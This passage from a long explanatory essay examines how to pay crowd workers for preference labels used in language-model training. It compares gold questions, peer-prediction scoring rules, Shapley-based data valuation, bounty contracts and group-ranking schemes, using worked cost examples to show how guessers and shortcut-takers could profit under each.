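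Another weakness of secret gold questions is that the platform chooses pairs with clear answers. In most of the pairs from the Prolific experiment, one answer discourages a harmful plan and the other helps with it, which a contributor can often see from the opening words. Someone who answers only the obvious pairs properly and guesses at random on the rest would pass nearly every gold question. If half the ordinary pairs are not obvious, half of this person's labels on those ordinary pairs are random.

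Such labels do less damage on true toss-ups, where honest votes are split anyway, than on pairs that careful readers would decide 70–30 after a minute's thought. Those 70–30 pairs are also where a developer has the most to learn from people. A platform can't use them as gold questions without punishing the 30% who honestly disagree with the majority.

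## Can contributors be paid by comparing their answers with each other's?

By collecting labels from several people and comparing them, a platform can pay even for work on pairs on which careful readers disagree. Economists call this peer prediction. There is no answer key to leak, and every pair can count towards a contributor's pay.

### Paying for agreement

The simplest rule pays two contributors whenever they give the same label on the same pair. Luis von Ahn and Laura Dabbish used it in 2004 in a computer game for labelling images. Suppose a match pays each contributor 40 cents, judging takes 10 cents' worth of effort, and honest contributors side with the majority 75% of the time. Two honest contributors agree on 62.5% of pairs, so each earns an average of 25 cents a label, or 15 cents after subtracting the effort. A guesser matches an honest contributor half the time and earns an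 average of 20 cents without that effort, so guessing pays better.

Contributors can earn even more if all of them always choose the first answer. They then agree every time and collect 40 cents a label without reading anything. This is an equilibrium, meaning that nobody can earn more by changing their own behaviour while the others keep doing the same. If one person judged honestly, they would pick the first answer only about half the time and average about 20 cents a label.

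A platform can defeat this particular arrangement by showing the two answers in a random order to each contributor. Contributors who always click the first answer will then agree only half the time, because the first answer is A for some of them and B for others.

Paying contributors simply for agreeing with each other also discourages honest labels when one label is much more common than the other. Suppose contributors mark single answers as safe or unsafe, and 90% of labels are "safe". When an answer looks unsafe to one contributor, the chance that another would mark it "unsafe" might rise from 10% to 40%. That still leaves a 60% chance that the other would mark it "safe", so the first contributor also marks it "safe" to have a better chance of being paid.

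### Subtracting agreement on unrelated pairs

In 2013 Anirban Dasgupta and Arpita Ghosh proposed a correction. Chen, Feng and Yu (2024), in *Carrot and Stick*, explain it with two contributors, Isabel and Julia, who both label pairs 1 and 2. Isabel's score for her label on pair 1 is

score = (1 if it matches Julia's label on pair 1) − (1 if it matches Julia's label on pair 2)

Isabel's opinion of pair 1 is unrelated to Julia's opinion of pair 2, so those labels can match only by chance. Subtracting these chance matches leaves only the agreement that comes from looking at the same pair.

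If everyone always chooses the first answer, Isabel matches Julia on both pairs and scores 1 − 1 = 0. If Isabel tosses a coin, she matches each of Julia's labels half the time and averages 0.5 − 0.5 = 0. If she answers honestly, she averages 0.625 − 0.5 = 0.125, provided that "first" and "second" are equally common. The correction also fixes the safety example, where reporting "unsafe" now earns an average of 0.40 − 0.10 = 0.30 and reporting "safe" earns an average of 0.60 − 0.90 = −0.30.

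A guesser's payments average zero, so any transaction cost makes guessing a loss on average. Suppose the platform pays $1.60 per point and the transaction cost is 5 cents a label. An honest contributor earns an average of 20 cents a label and keeps 5 cents after the transaction cost and effort, while a guesser loses an average of 5 cents. Raising the payment per point doesn't change the guesser's loss, because the average payment for guessing stays at zero.

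Guessers reduce what honest contributors earn. If a share s of Julia's possible replacements are guessers, the honest score falls to 0.125 × (1 − s), because nobody can expect to agree with a coin toss more than half the time. At $1.60 per point, honest contributors just break even when a quarter of labels are random. If the share is higher, they lose money and may leave before the guessers do, which would raise the random share further.

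### When contributors don't pay for negative scores

These averages depend on charging people for negative scores. An honest label scores 1 about 31% of the time, 0 half the time, and −1 about 19% of the time. At $1.60 per point, honest contributors owe the platform $1.60 on nearly one label in five. A platform that holds no deposit can't easily collect this money.

If it sets negative scores to zero instead, the guesser averages 0.25 points a label, since a quarter of random labels match on the bonus pair and miss on the penalty pair. The honest contributor averages 0.3125. The difference is worth 10 cents, which equals the cost of the effort. Guessing and judging are therefore equally profitable per label, but the guesser works much faster.

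The table gives the average profit per label in cents, after effort and fees.

| Treatment of negative scores | Honest contributor | Guesser |
|---|---|---|
| Contributor pays them | +5 | −5 |
| Platform sets them to zero, label by label | +35 | +35 |
| Platform adds up 100 labels, then sets a negative total to zero | +5.2 | −0.5 |
| Platform adds one point to every score | +165 | +155 |

A deposit of $1.60 per label would restore the first row. The third row needs no deposit, because good and bad luck mostly cancel over 100 labels. An honest contributor's total is therefore rarely negative, and the guesser's positive totals are small. With batches of 400, the guesser's average income would fall from 4.5 cents a label to 2.3. Contributors would have to wait until the end of a batch to be paid, as they do with gold questions.

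Adding a constant to each payment doesn't change which label earns more in the theory, but it pays people simply for taking part, and a guesser can take part many times an hour.

### Three answers and three contributors

Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule needs two people to label the same pair, but many preference datasets have only one label per pair. It also treats pairs as unrelated and interchangeable. Comparisons are related, however, when a prompt has several answers, since someone who prefers A to B and B to C will probably prefer A to C. Chen and colleagues designed a payment rule that uses this connection.

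Suppose that a prompt has three answers, A, B and C. Ann compares A with B, Ben compares C with B, and Cara compares C with A. Write each label as 1 if the contributor picks the answer named first and −1 otherwise. Ann's payment in points is

payment = (Ann's label × Ben's label) − (Ann's label × Cara's label)

Ben's vote determines the bonus and Cara's determines the penalty. If Ann picks A over B, she gains a point when Ben picks C over B and loses one when he picks B. She gains another point when Cara picks A over C and loses one when Cara picks C. Her total is 2 if the other two votes put A above C and C above B. It is −2 if they put B above C and C above A, because the three votes then form a cycle. If Ben and Cara both pick C, or both reject it, her total is 0.

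When Ann honestly prefers A, she has some evidence that A is good and B is bad, so she should expect Ben to reject B more often than Cara rejects A. Chen and colleagues use *uniform dominance* to mean that, whichever answer Ann prefers, Ben's label is more likely than Cara's to match hers. They prove that their payment is essentially the only one that makes honesty the best choice whenever this condition holds. A platform can only rescale the payment or add an amount that depends on the other two votes.

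Uniform dominance follows from two assumptions. Before reading the answers, contributors must have no reason to expect one of them to be more popular. Preferences must also satisfy *strong stochastic transitivity*. For example, if 60% of people prefer A to C and 70% prefer C to B, then more than 70% must prefer A to B. Preferences that follow the Bradley-Terry model always satisfy this condition.

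Real preferences might not satisfy this assumption. Nearly everyone prefers a poem to the same poem with a spelling mistake. If just over half of readers prefer a different poem to the correct version, the assumption requires nearly everyone to prefer the different poem to the misspelt one. That is unlikely when tastes in poetry vary so much. Chen and colleagues give an example in which 90% of people agree when comparing neighbouring items in a ranking, but only 60% agree when comparing the best item with the worst. By their formula, an honest contributor in this example loses about 0.2 points per label.

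If both assumptions hold, honest labelling is an equilibrium, and it pays at least as much as any other equilibrium in which everyone follows the same strategy. The proof covers the other possible strategies. If people sometimes randomise, they must expect the same payment from both labels, which happens only when their labels have no connection to what they think. Such labels earn zero on average, and so does always choosing the same position. The only other strategy is to report the opposite of one's opinion every time. If everyone does this, the products in the formula stay the same, so it pays as well as honesty, but a few gold questions would reveal it.

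The incentive to label honestly depends on the third answer, C. Suppose 75% of people prefer A to B under the Bradley-Terry model. If C's score is halfway between those of A and B, Ann averages 0.27 points for an honest label. If C's score is 3 points above A's, almost everyone picks C in both of the other comparisons, and Ann averages only 0.03. A platform would have to choose third answers similar in quality to A and B, or pay far more per point.

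It also needs comparisons that form triangles. Chen and colleagues calculate that completing the triangles requires at most six times as many comparisons as the developer wanted, counting each pair in both orders. Three times as many is enough if the platform treats a vote for A over B as a vote against B over A. Developers who collect several answers per prompt already have most of these comparisons.

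### Sushi and Lady Gaga

Chen and colleagues tested the rule on a Japanese survey in which people ranked ten kinds of sushi. They used 249 women aged 30 to 49 who had spent more than five minutes on the ranking, most of whom grew up in the same regions. For each woman, they drew three kinds of sushi and two other people, calculated her payment, and averaged it over 100 such draws. More than 75% of the women would have received a positive amount. When they replaced all the labels with coin tosses, about half would have. Replacing only one woman's labels while the others stayed honest also lowered her payments.

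But up to a quarter of these careful, fairly similar women would have earned nothing or lost money. Some of this is bad luck in the draws, but some of the women probably have unusual taste in sushi. Chen and colleagues report that the rule still worked in less uniform groups.

They also adapted it to social networks, rewarding agreement with a friend and penalizing agreement with a stranger. On the music site Last.fm, where 32% of the 1,892 users in the data listened to Lady Gaga, honest reports of whether they did would have averaged 0.37 points, and random reports nearly zero. This suggests that a platform could base each contributor's bonus on agreement with someone who has similar tastes, although one person with two accounts could easily fake that similarity.

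For platforms that can't charge contributors, Chen and colleagues suggest adding 1 to every payment. But the payments are −2, 0 and 2, so the platform would have to add 2 to keep any from being negative. In the example with C halfway between A and B, an honest contributor would then average 2.27 points and a guesser 2, so most of the payment wouldn't depend on answering honestly.

### Why a good average is not enough

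An honest label can pay more on average and still be the worse choice for someone who can't afford a loss. *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (Zhang, Pennock and colleagues, 2025) shows this with a version of Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule in which a contributor labels two pairs, and each pair is the penalty pair for the other.

At the 62.5% agreement rate used earlier, an honest contributor scores +1 on each pair 20% of the time, −1 on each pair 7% of the time, and a total of zero otherwise. At $1.60 per point, the contributor gains $3.20 in the first case and owes $3.20 in the second. Someone who chooses the first answer both times always totals zero, because each bonus cancels the other pair's penalty. A contributor who has only $2 in the account, or whom the platform would expel after a negative total, may well prefer the certain zero.

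Risk aversion is only one reason for such a choice. Platforms often pay a fixed bonus for scores above a cutoff, which makes contributors care about their chance of reaching the cutoff rather than their average score. Zhang and colleagues therefore require a stronger property, *stochastic dominance*. When everyone else is honest, an honest contributor must be at least as likely to reach any given score as someone who reports anything else. Honesty is then the best choice for anyone who prefers a higher score to a lower one, whatever their attitude to risk.

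A lottery can give this property to any rule that makes honesty best on average. The platform converts the score into a chance of winning a fixed prize, so that −1 becomes 0%, 0 becomes 50% and 1 becomes 100%. A contributor can then gain only by raising the chance of winning. But a guesser wins 50% of the time and an honest contributor 56%, so the lottery pays guessers almost as well as honest people. It also makes pay depend mostly on luck. Zhang and colleagues measure this with *sensitivity*, which is how much the average score rises with effort, divided by the score's standard deviation. Replacing a plain agreement score over 100 questions with a single lottery cuts sensitivity by a factor of ten. Separate lotteries for small groups of questions recover part of the loss.

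### Enforced agreement

Zhang and colleagues also propose a rule that needs no lottery. The platform decides in advance how many labels of each kind it will count, for example 50 "first" and 50 "second" in a batch of 100. If a contributor submits 60 "first" labels, the platform reverses ten of them at random for scoring. It then pays the contributor according to how many of the resulting labels match another contributor's. Someone who always chooses the first answer has 50 labels reversed and matches half the time, even if everybody else does the same.

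They prove that honesty is stochastically dominant under this rule when there are only two labels and people's labels are positively correlated. Because the quota is fixed, a contributor who misreports can only swap labels that are likely to match for labels that are less likely to match. The proof doesn't extend to three or more labels, so it wouldn't cover an eight-point scale.

This property makes it safe to pay a bonus above a cutoff, so contributors never have to pay anything back. In a batch of 100, honest contributors who agree 62.5% of the time lose about one match to the reversals and average 61.5. If the cutoff is 60 matches, they get the bonus about two thirds of the time, and guessers get it about 3% of the time. A $30 bonus then gives an honest contributor an average of $20 a batch, the same income as before, and a guesser 85 cents. A transaction cost of one cent per label, or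 $1 a batch, would make guessing unprofitable. Without a transaction cost, a guesser who needs five seconds a label still makes about $6 an hour.

The result depends heavily on whom the platform picks for the comparison. If it compares an honest contributor's labels with a guesser's, the honest contributor has the same 3% chance of the bonus as the guesser. Comparing each batch with several people's labels would avoid this.

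To estimate total costs, Zhang and colleagues simulated 50 contributors and 500 tasks, with correlations taken from real labels of chemical compounds. Enforced agreement with a bonus was the cheapest way to obtain a given level of effort, and its advantage grew as the required effort rose. Only the top quarter of scores earned the bonus in these simulations, so three quarters of contributors received nothing, which real contributors might not accept.

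### Agreement on whole rankings

Contributors who see several answers to a prompt can also rank them all. Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Information Elicitation by Ordinal Agreement*, split each ranking into pairs. A contributor gains a point for every pair that another person put in the same order and loses a point for every pair in the opposite order. Four answers make six pairs. If two people disagree only about which answer is worst, they agree on five pairs and disagree on one, and each scores 4. (Statisticians know the number of disagreements as the Kendall tau distance.)

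The method has its own assumption, *stochastic order consistency*. Whatever the true order of two answers, a contributor must be more likely to see them in that order than in reverse, with everything else about the answers unchanged. If no answer is a favourite in advance, honest contributors can then expect others to agree with them on any pair more often than not. The method allows contributors to differ in accuracy, unlike *Carrot and Stick*.

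Under these conditions an honest ranking is stochastically dominant. The proof starts from a false ranking and swaps two neighbouring items at a time until the ranking is honest. Each swap changes the order of only one pair, and other people are more likely to agree with the corrected order, so every swap improves the contributor's chances of reaching any given score.

If the platform asks about only two answers, this rule simply adds a point when contributors agree and deducts one when they don't. An honest label averages 0.625 − 0.375 = 0.25 points, and a coin toss averages zero. So for ordinary preference labels, the simplest rule already protects risk-averse contributors, provided that the platform shuffles the answers. Chen and colleagues point out that everyone could otherwise submit the same fixed ranking, so they suggest shuffling the answers for each contributor and also rephrasing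 them.

They tested the rule on simulated rankings and on the sushi survey. In the simulations, honest contributors were more likely to reach any given score. With the sushi rankings, this was true of most scores. When they scrambled one person's sushi ranking step by step, that person's average payment fell, so the rule responds to partial carelessness as well as to pure guessing.

### Minority tastes

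All of these rules favour contributors whose tastes are common. Suppose that 70% of contributors like short answers, 30% like long ones, and everybody knows it. Under Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule, an honest member of the majority averages 0.70 − 0.50 = 0.20 points. An honest member of the minority averages 0.30 − 0.50 = −0.20 points, which is worse than the zero that a guesser averages. Members of the minority can raise their average to 0.20 by voting for short answers instead.

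*Carrot and Stick* acknowledges that polarised tastes break its assumptions, but considers it reasonable to assume that people have similar preferences when they judge the quality of a language model's output. That is true of factual errors but less convincing for length, layout and refusals.

A more sophisticated way of comparing labels may not help. Chen and colleagues (2026) prove that if order consistency fails, there are situations in which no fixed rule that scores a report only against another person's makes honesty an equilibrium. The proof covers rules that treat all answers alike and pay more for matching a perfectly informed person.

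Asking contributors for more information is another option. The economist Drazen Prelec's Bayesian Truth Serum of 2004 asks each person for an answer and a prediction of how others will answer. In the notation of Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026), in *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, the score for giving answer k is

ln(actual share of k / predicted share of k) + a score for the accuracy of the prediction

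The predicted share is the geometric mean of everyone's predictions. Suppose that 30% of people prefer the long answer but the crowd predicted only 20%. The first term is then ln(30/20) = 0.41 for the long answer and ln(70/80) = −0.13 for the short one, so an unpopular opinion can earn more than a popular one. The scheme rewards honesty because people treat their own taste as evidence about other people's. Those who prefer the long answer therefore expect it to be more common than the crowd predicts, which is what the first term rewards.

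The scheme is a poor fit for preference labels. Prelec's guarantee needs a large crowd for each question, and contributors have to predict other people's answers as well as give their own. When the answer and prediction scores have equal weight, all contributors' scores add up to zero, so the platform would have to add money to cover effort and fees, and guessers would collect it too. Later versions work with small groups. One of them, the Peer Truth Serum, drops the predictions and pays more for matching on a rare label. If the order of the two answers is shuffled, "first" and "second" are equally common, so the method reduces to paying for plain agreement. Mytsyk and colleagues use these scores to train a language model to stop flattering its users, so their results aren't evidence about paid people.

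### Shared beliefs

The proofs also assume that contributors start from the same beliefs about how opinions are distributed. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) calls this unrealistic assumption the biggest barrier to using peer prediction in practice. In its scheme, forecasters predict one participant's answer with and without seeing a second participant's, and the second participant earns more the more their answer improves the forecast. The paper proves that even if beliefs differ, lying gains a participant very little when there are enough participants and forecasters with representative beliefs, because a lie that would fool one particular person is unlikely to fool the average one.

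The number of participants that is enough can be very large. Suppose labels agree 62.5% of the time, beliefs about an answer's popularity differ by up to about a third, and the required certainty is 95%. By the formula, about 4,400 participants on the same question and as many forecasters are enough to keep the gain from lying below a third of what an honest answer earns. Smaller crowds may also work, since the formula gives only a sufficient number, but a preference pair rarely gets even 15 labels. Qiu and colleagues tested the scheme on language models, which can answer the same question as often as a researcher likes.

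### Shortcuts that everyone can see

Even when the answers are shuffled, people can still agree on something other than position, such as length. If everyone picks the longer answer, they match on every pair. The longer answer comes first half the time, so they match on unrelated pairs only half the time. Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule then pays them 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 points per label, four times what honest contributors earn. The three-person rule pays them two thirds of a point on average, the most that any crowd can get, because votes based on length never form a cycle. Enforced agreement also pays them in full.

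The theorems don't cover this shortcut because they assume that a label can depend only on the contributor's opinion of the answers, or on chance. Chen and colleagues (2026) call such cues the largest limitation of their rule, and give the example of reviewers who rank papers by the authors' universities instead of by quality.

Contributors can profit from always picking the longer answer, without coordinating with each other. If all other contributors are honest and prefer the longer answer 60% of the time, someone who always picks it scores 0.60 − 0.50 = 0.10 points without reading anything. At $1.60 per point, less a 5-cent fee, that is a profit of 11 cents a label, compared with 5 cents for honest work. As more people do this, it becomes more profitable and honest judgement becomes less so. The resulting labels are probably also more harmful than random ones, since their errors follow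 a pattern, as in the experiments by Cho and colleagues.

These tests can't show whether paid contributors would actually behave like this. The researchers calculated what recorded or simulated labels would have earned. The sushi eaters filled in a survey without any such payment rule, so they had no reason to look for shortcuts. A useful trial would pay people under one of these rules for several weeks, long enough for them to learn what earns money, and then compare their labels with those of contributors on a fixed wage.

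Rephrasing the answers, as Chen and colleagues suggest, could hide differences in length. But many people judge a chatbot partly by its wording, and contributors would no longer be judging what the model wrote. A simpler defence is to mix in a few gold questions in which the shorter answer is clearly better. Someone who always picks the longer answer would get them all wrong. The platform would need similar questions for bullet points, confident tone and any other feature that contributors can spot without reading.

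## Can contributors be paid for how much they improve the model?

A developer buys labels to get a better model, so a platform could pay contributors for how much their labels improve it. The platform would train one model with a contributor's labels and one without, and evaluate both on a test set of comparisons it had kept back. Contributors could then work on close pairs, and their labels wouldn't have to match anyone else's. Always picking the longer answer would earn little, unless the people who labelled the test set had the same habit.

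### Three ways to measure an improvement

The usual measure of model quality is the loss L on the test set. For each comparison, the platform takes −ln of the probability the model gave to the answer people chose, then averages the results. A model that gives every pair even odds has a loss of ln 2, about 0.69, and better models have lower losses.

Suppose Maya and Tom carefully label similar prompts, while a third contributor guesses. The platform trains a model on every combination of their labels.

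| Labels used in training | Test loss |
|---|---|
| None | 0.69 |
| The guesser's | 0.69 |
| Maya's or Tom's | 0.63 |
| Maya's and Tom's | 0.61 |
| Maya's or Tom's, plus the guesser's | 0.64 |
| All three | 0.62 |

The simplest rule pays for the drop in loss when a contribution arrives:

payment = L(model before the contribution) − L(model after it)

The leave-one-out value compares the final model with one that lacks a single person's labels:

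payment = L(model without this person's labels) − L(model with everyone's labels)

The Shapley value averages a person's effect over all orders in which contributors could join. Let v(S) be the drop in loss that a group S achieves together, and n the number of contributors. Person i then receives

φ_i = sum over all groups S without i of [|S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S with i) − v(S)]

The first bracket is the share of orders in which exactly the members of S come before i.

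The next table gives the payments at $10 for every 0.01 of loss. For the first rule, Maya arrives first, then Tom, then the guesser.

| Rule | Maya | Tom | Guesser | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drop on arrival | $60 | $20 | −$10 | $70 |
| Leave-one-out | $20 | $20 | −$10 | $30 |
| Shapley value | $38.33 | $38.33 | −$6.67 | $70 |

Under the first rule, Maya earns three times as much as Tom for equally good work because she contributed earlier. Leave-one-out treats them equally but underpays both, since each could mostly replace the other. The Shapley value splits the credit between them, and the payments still add up to the whole improvement. *Data Banzhaf* (Wang and Jia, 2022) lists four conditions, and only the Shapley value meets all four. Contributors who add nothing earn nothing, those who add the same to every group earn the same, the payments add up to the total improvement, and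 if the platform adds two test scores together, each contributor's payment is the sum of what they would earn under each score.

All three rules charge the guesser, so the platform again needs a deposit to collect the money.

### The bounty scheme

Besides the deposit, refund and take scheme, Harris and Waggoner designed one that pays for the drop in loss on arrival. A sponsor, which they call the provider, supplies the money and the test set. A smart contract then runs the scheme:

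1. The provider pays in a bounty of B units, say $1,000 in units of $1, and chooses a loss that runs from 0 to 1.
2. The provider splits a secret test set into 100 parts and publishes a hash of each, a short code that would no longer match if anyone altered the part. The contract picks ten parts at random, and the provider has to reveal them.
3. Each contributor deposits one unit and submits data, which changes the model from h_before to h_after.
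4. At the end, the provider reveals the other 90 parts. The contract checks them against the hashes and pays each contributor L(h_before) − L(h_after).

Under the contract, the first contributor in effect receives L(h_0), the loss of the original model, and passes L(h_1) to the second, who passes L(h_2) to the third, and so on. Someone who makes the model worse passes on more than they received, and the difference comes out of their deposit.

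These payments are at most $1, so the contract repeats the calculation B times. Doing this properly would require a $1,000 deposit from everyone, which Harris and Waggoner consider infeasible. Instead, anyone whose balance falls below one unit drops out and keeps what is left.

This shortcut greatly weakens the penalty. Suppose the guesser arrives between Maya and Tom and raises the loss from 0.63 to 0.64. The guesser loses one cent in the first repetition and drops out with 99 cents. After that, the contract compares Tom's model, at 0.62, with Maya's, at 0.63, and pays him one cent per repetition. Tom earns about $10 instead of the $20 he would have earned without the guesser.

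Random labels sometimes improve the test loss by luck, and then the guesser stays in for all 1,000 repetitions. If a guesser follows someone who stays in, and is equally likely to lower or raise the loss by 0.001, the guesser earns $1 when the loss falls and loses a tenth of a cent when it rises. That averages about 50 cents in profit before fees. Harris and Waggoner mention that contributors could deposit more to cover further losses, but doubt that contributors would benefit. Larger deposits would, however, make guessers pay more when their labels raise the loss.

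The contract never returns the unspent part of the bounty. If all three contributors stayed in throughout, it would pay out $70 and lock up $930 permanently. Harris and Waggoner accept this waste because a provider who got the remainder back could profit from a test set that makes good data look useless. The ten revealed parts guard against another trick, in which the provider hides wrong labels in the test set and then enters under another name with matching wrong labels. Contributors who see wrong labels in the revealed parts can refuse to participate.

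### Can anyone measure the effect of one label?

Suppose 100,000 preference labels lower the loss by 0.07, an average of 0.0000007 per label. If the payment for a label is the bounty multiplied by the reduction in loss, the bounty would have to be about $71,000 for the average payment to cover a transaction cost of 5 cents. It would have to be about $214,000 to cover 10 cents of effort as well, and contributors would receive $15,000 of that.

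Measuring a label's effect on the model is harder than funding the payments. Training involves chance, for example in the order of the data, so two models trained on the same labels have slightly different losses. If the loss typically varies by 0.001 from run to run, the difference between two runs is typically about 0.0014, or 2,000 times the effect of an average label. At a bounty of $214,000 per unit of loss, chance would typically raise or lower the payment for each label by about $300, while the average label's effect is worth 15 cents. If the platform set negative payments to zero, a label chosen by coin toss would earn about $120 on average.

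Averaging over many runs reduces this noise, but even shrinking it to the size of the effect would take about four million runs with the label and four million without.

Wang and Jia found the same problem with images. They calculated leave-one-out and Shapley values for pictures from the CIFAR10 dataset five times, changing only the random numbers used in training. They compared the rankings using the Spearman coefficient, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and about 0 when they are unrelated. The coefficient averaged 0.001 for leave-one-out and 0.038 for the Shapley value. Mislabelled pictures often got similar values to correctly labelled ones.

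They recommend the Banzhaf value, which gives every group S the same weight, because its rankings withstand more noise than those of the other two. It would pay the guesser in the example −$7.50. But it can't recover an effect 2,000 times smaller than the noise, and its payments don't generally add up to the total improvement.

The bounty scheme avoids this noise by updating one model step by step instead of retraining it, so the contract can calculate exactly how much each update changed the loss. However, that change can still be a poor measure of the contributor's work, because an honest label can raise the loss on a given test set at a given moment, and a random one can lower it.

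Measuring whole batches of labels is more realistic. With ten training runs that include the batch and ten that leave it out, 1,300 average labels lower the loss by about twice the noise that remains after averaging the runs. At a minute per comparison, an honest newcomer would work for more than 21 hours before the platform could tell what the work was worth. Later batches usually improve the model less than early ones, so they would have to be even larger.

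A platform should also measure loss, not just accuracy. On the earlier 70–30 pair, making a fifth of the labels random raises the loss of a model with plenty of data from 0.611 to 0.615 but leaves its accuracy at 70%. Payments based on accuracy would therefore not reflect the damage done by the guessers.

### A live system that pays for lower loss

*Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2025) describes Gauntlet, a system that has paid contributors in tokens with monetary value for measured drops in loss. Anyone could join the training of a language model with 1.2 billion parameters. Participants submitted updates to the model itself, typically calculated from about 400,000 text tokens (words or parts of words) per round. A validator applied a scaled-down version of an update and checked how far the loss fell.

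Even with contributions of this size, the same participant could get very different scores in consecutive rounds. Rankings within a round were more reliable, so Gauntlet keeps a running rating of each participant, similar to a chess rating, and bases payments on that. It subtracts the lowest score from everyone's and squares the result, so the worst participant gets nothing. In a simulation, this rating soon separated a participant who processed twice as much data from an ordinary one, and both from one whose copy of the model was out of date.

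The finished model did about as well on standard tests as one trained conventionally for the same number of steps. *Covenant-72B* (2026) uses the same scoring for a model with 72 billion parameters. Paying for measured improvement can therefore work with an open crowd if contributions are large and the platform scores the same people repeatedly. A person who submits 50 preference labels and leaves meets neither condition.

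### Estimating the effect without retraining

Influence functions estimate how the test loss would change if one training example had slightly more weight. For a training example z, the basic formula is

influence ≈ (1/n) × (gradient of the test loss) × H⁻¹ × (gradient of the loss on z)

where n is the number of examples and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. The gradients give the direction in which each example pulls the model, so an example earns money if it pulls the same way as the test set.

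*Rewarding High-Quality Data via Influence for Linear Regression* (Richardson, Filos-Ratsikas and Faltings, 2019) bases payments on this idea. The basic formula averages to zero over the training data, so the paper adds a second-order term. On a dataset of red wines, the added term cut the error of the estimate from 1.6% to 0.01%.

They also work out what uninformed contributors earn. Let p be the honest share of the data, and r the average squared difference between the predictions of a model trained on honest reports and one trained on uninformed reports. If the platform has its own honest test set, the payments are

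honest report: 2r(1 − p)² / n

uninformed report: −2rp(1 − p) / n

With 80% honest reports, an honest one earns 0.08r/n and an uninformed one loses 0.32r/n. Guessers lose money at any mixture, so they should stay away. But multiplying each payment by the number of people who receive it shows that the guessers' losses exactly equal the honest contributors' gains. When no guessers are left, the formula pays honest people nothing, as in the deposit, refund and take scheme. (It leaves out the benefit of making an honest model more precise, which would still earn them something.)

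Late contributors earn little too. If the platform starts with Q uninformed examples, then after x honest examples the next is worth 2Q²r/(Q + x)³. After Q honest examples, the next pays an eighth of what the first did. Richardson and colleagues see this as a good reason to report early. But if the payment starts at 80 cents, a contributor whose effort costs 10 cents also has a reason to stop once it has fallen to 10 cents.

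A platform without its own test set can build one from contributors' reports. Honest reports then earn more only if

p > 1/2 + (R_honest − R_uninformed) / 2r

where each R is the error that remains when a model learns from one kind of report and predicts more of the same kind. Coin-tossers are unpredictable, so R_uninformed is high and honest people can earn more even as a minority. Guessers who all follow one rule are perfectly predictable. If R_uninformed is zero and R_honest is 0.4r, more than 70% of reports have to be honest.

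The proofs cover linear regression, which fits a straight line or its equivalent in more dimensions, and the experiments used existing datasets instead of paid contributors. For a language model, H would have a row and a column for each of the billions of parameters. *Data Optimization for LLMs* (2026), a survey, lists ways to reduce the computation, such as compressing the gradients or using a language model to estimate an example's value. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026) combines influence functions with Shapley values and the measured gain of a stand-in model. It checks these estimates against a leave-one-out gain that the same system calculates, so good agreement wouldn't prove that the prices match real improvements.

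### Shapley values for preference data

Calculating exact Shapley values normally requires training a model on every combination of contributors' data. Nine contributors have 511 combinations, and each additional contributor roughly doubles that number. Platforms can estimate the values from a random sample of the orders in which contributors' data could be added, but each order still requires a series of training runs.

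Tamine, Sakhi and colleagues (2025), in *Shapley-based Data Valuation for LLM Alignment via Sequential Preference Optimization*, found a way to value nine sources of preference data with nine training runs. Their method works for DPO and similar training methods. They train one model on each source and record how this changes the log-probability of every candidate answer. To predict the effect of several sources together, they add up the changes:

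score of an answer = its log-probability in the original model + the sum of the changes from each source

For every combination of sources S, a reward model grades the highest-scoring answer to each prompt. The average grade is v(S) in the Shapley formula.

The addition is exact only if training on each source, one after another, reaches a perfect solution. Tamine and colleagues therefore compared their predictions with models actually trained on three, six or nine sources. The errors were at most twice as large as the differences between repeated training runs. That may be accurate enough to value a source with thousands of comparisons, but a single contributor's effect would usually be too small to distinguish from the error.

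If random labels left the model unchanged, a contributor who guessed would have a Shapley value of exactly zero and would lose money if there were any transaction cost. In practice, a model partly memorises random labels, so the value would vary around zero.

The nine sources were parts of UltraFeedback, whose labels come from GPT-4, so the study did not test guessing by people. Three reward models gave broadly similar values, though two sources stood out under one of them. A platform that used this method would pay people according to the scores of a reward model trained on someone else's preferences.

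### Points for competing groups

*Crowd-SFT* (Sotiropoulos, Thottungal Valapu and colleagues, 2025) measures the performance of groups of users rather than individuals. Each group trains its own copy of a language model, and the copy that comes closest to a target becomes the starting point for the next round. With m groups, everyone in the best group gets m points, everyone in the second-best gets m − 1, and so on down to 1. The paper deals with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from example answers, but suggests that the same approach could train a reward model.

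The researchers tested the two halves of this idea separately. In the language-model experiment, they trained models to write Reddit comments that expressed a given emotion. They took 100 comments per emotion from the GoEmotions dataset and used a classifier to place each comment in a space with 28 dimensions, one for each emotion. The target for each emotion was the average position of its 100 comments.

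The researchers trained one model on all 100 comments at once. They also made three copies of a model, divided the comments among them, kept the copy whose output was closest to the target and removed the comments it had used. After three rounds, the copy they kept was closer to the target than the single model by 55% for neutral comments, 20% for disappointment and 5% for nervousness. Some of this gain may come from picking the best of three copies by the same measure they report. No users took part, and nobody received points.

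The points appear only in a simulation, which contains no language model. The researchers represented each user by their tastes in film genres, taken from the MovieLens dataset, and the model by a position in the same space. The target was the taste of one randomly chosen user. In each round, a group pulled its copy of the model towards the average taste of its members, weighted by their points. The simulated expert picked a wrong copy 5% of the time.

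After 100 rounds, the researchers compared users' points with their estimated Shapley values. They tried 10 to 100 users in two to five groups, with three ways of forming groups and three ways of measuring distance, and ran each combination 50 times. The correlation between points and Shapley values fell as the number of users rose, whichever grouping method and distance measure they used. Adding groups helped, but not enough to offset the effect of adding users. Grouping methods with some randomness gave fairer points than fixed rules did.

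The decline occurs because each person's points depend mostly on the other members of their group. With 100 users in three groups, each group has about 33 members, so one person supplies about 3% of the group's average taste.

A guesser can exploit this because even the worst group earns points. Someone with little influence who lands in one of three random groups is equally likely to get 3, 2 or 1 points, and can expect about two points a round, the same as the average user. Over 100 rounds the guesser collects around 200 points, and even someone who always ruined their group's work would collect 100. Since points also give users more weight, the guesser ends up with as much say over the model as an average honest person.

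Subtracting two points from every payment would bring the guesser's average to zero, but members of the last group would then owe money. Sotiropoulos and colleagues assume that everyone takes part honestly, and leave inconsistent and hostile users to later work. The high correlations in small groups therefore show that points can track honest people's influence, but not that points deter guessing.

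### Does honesty pay?

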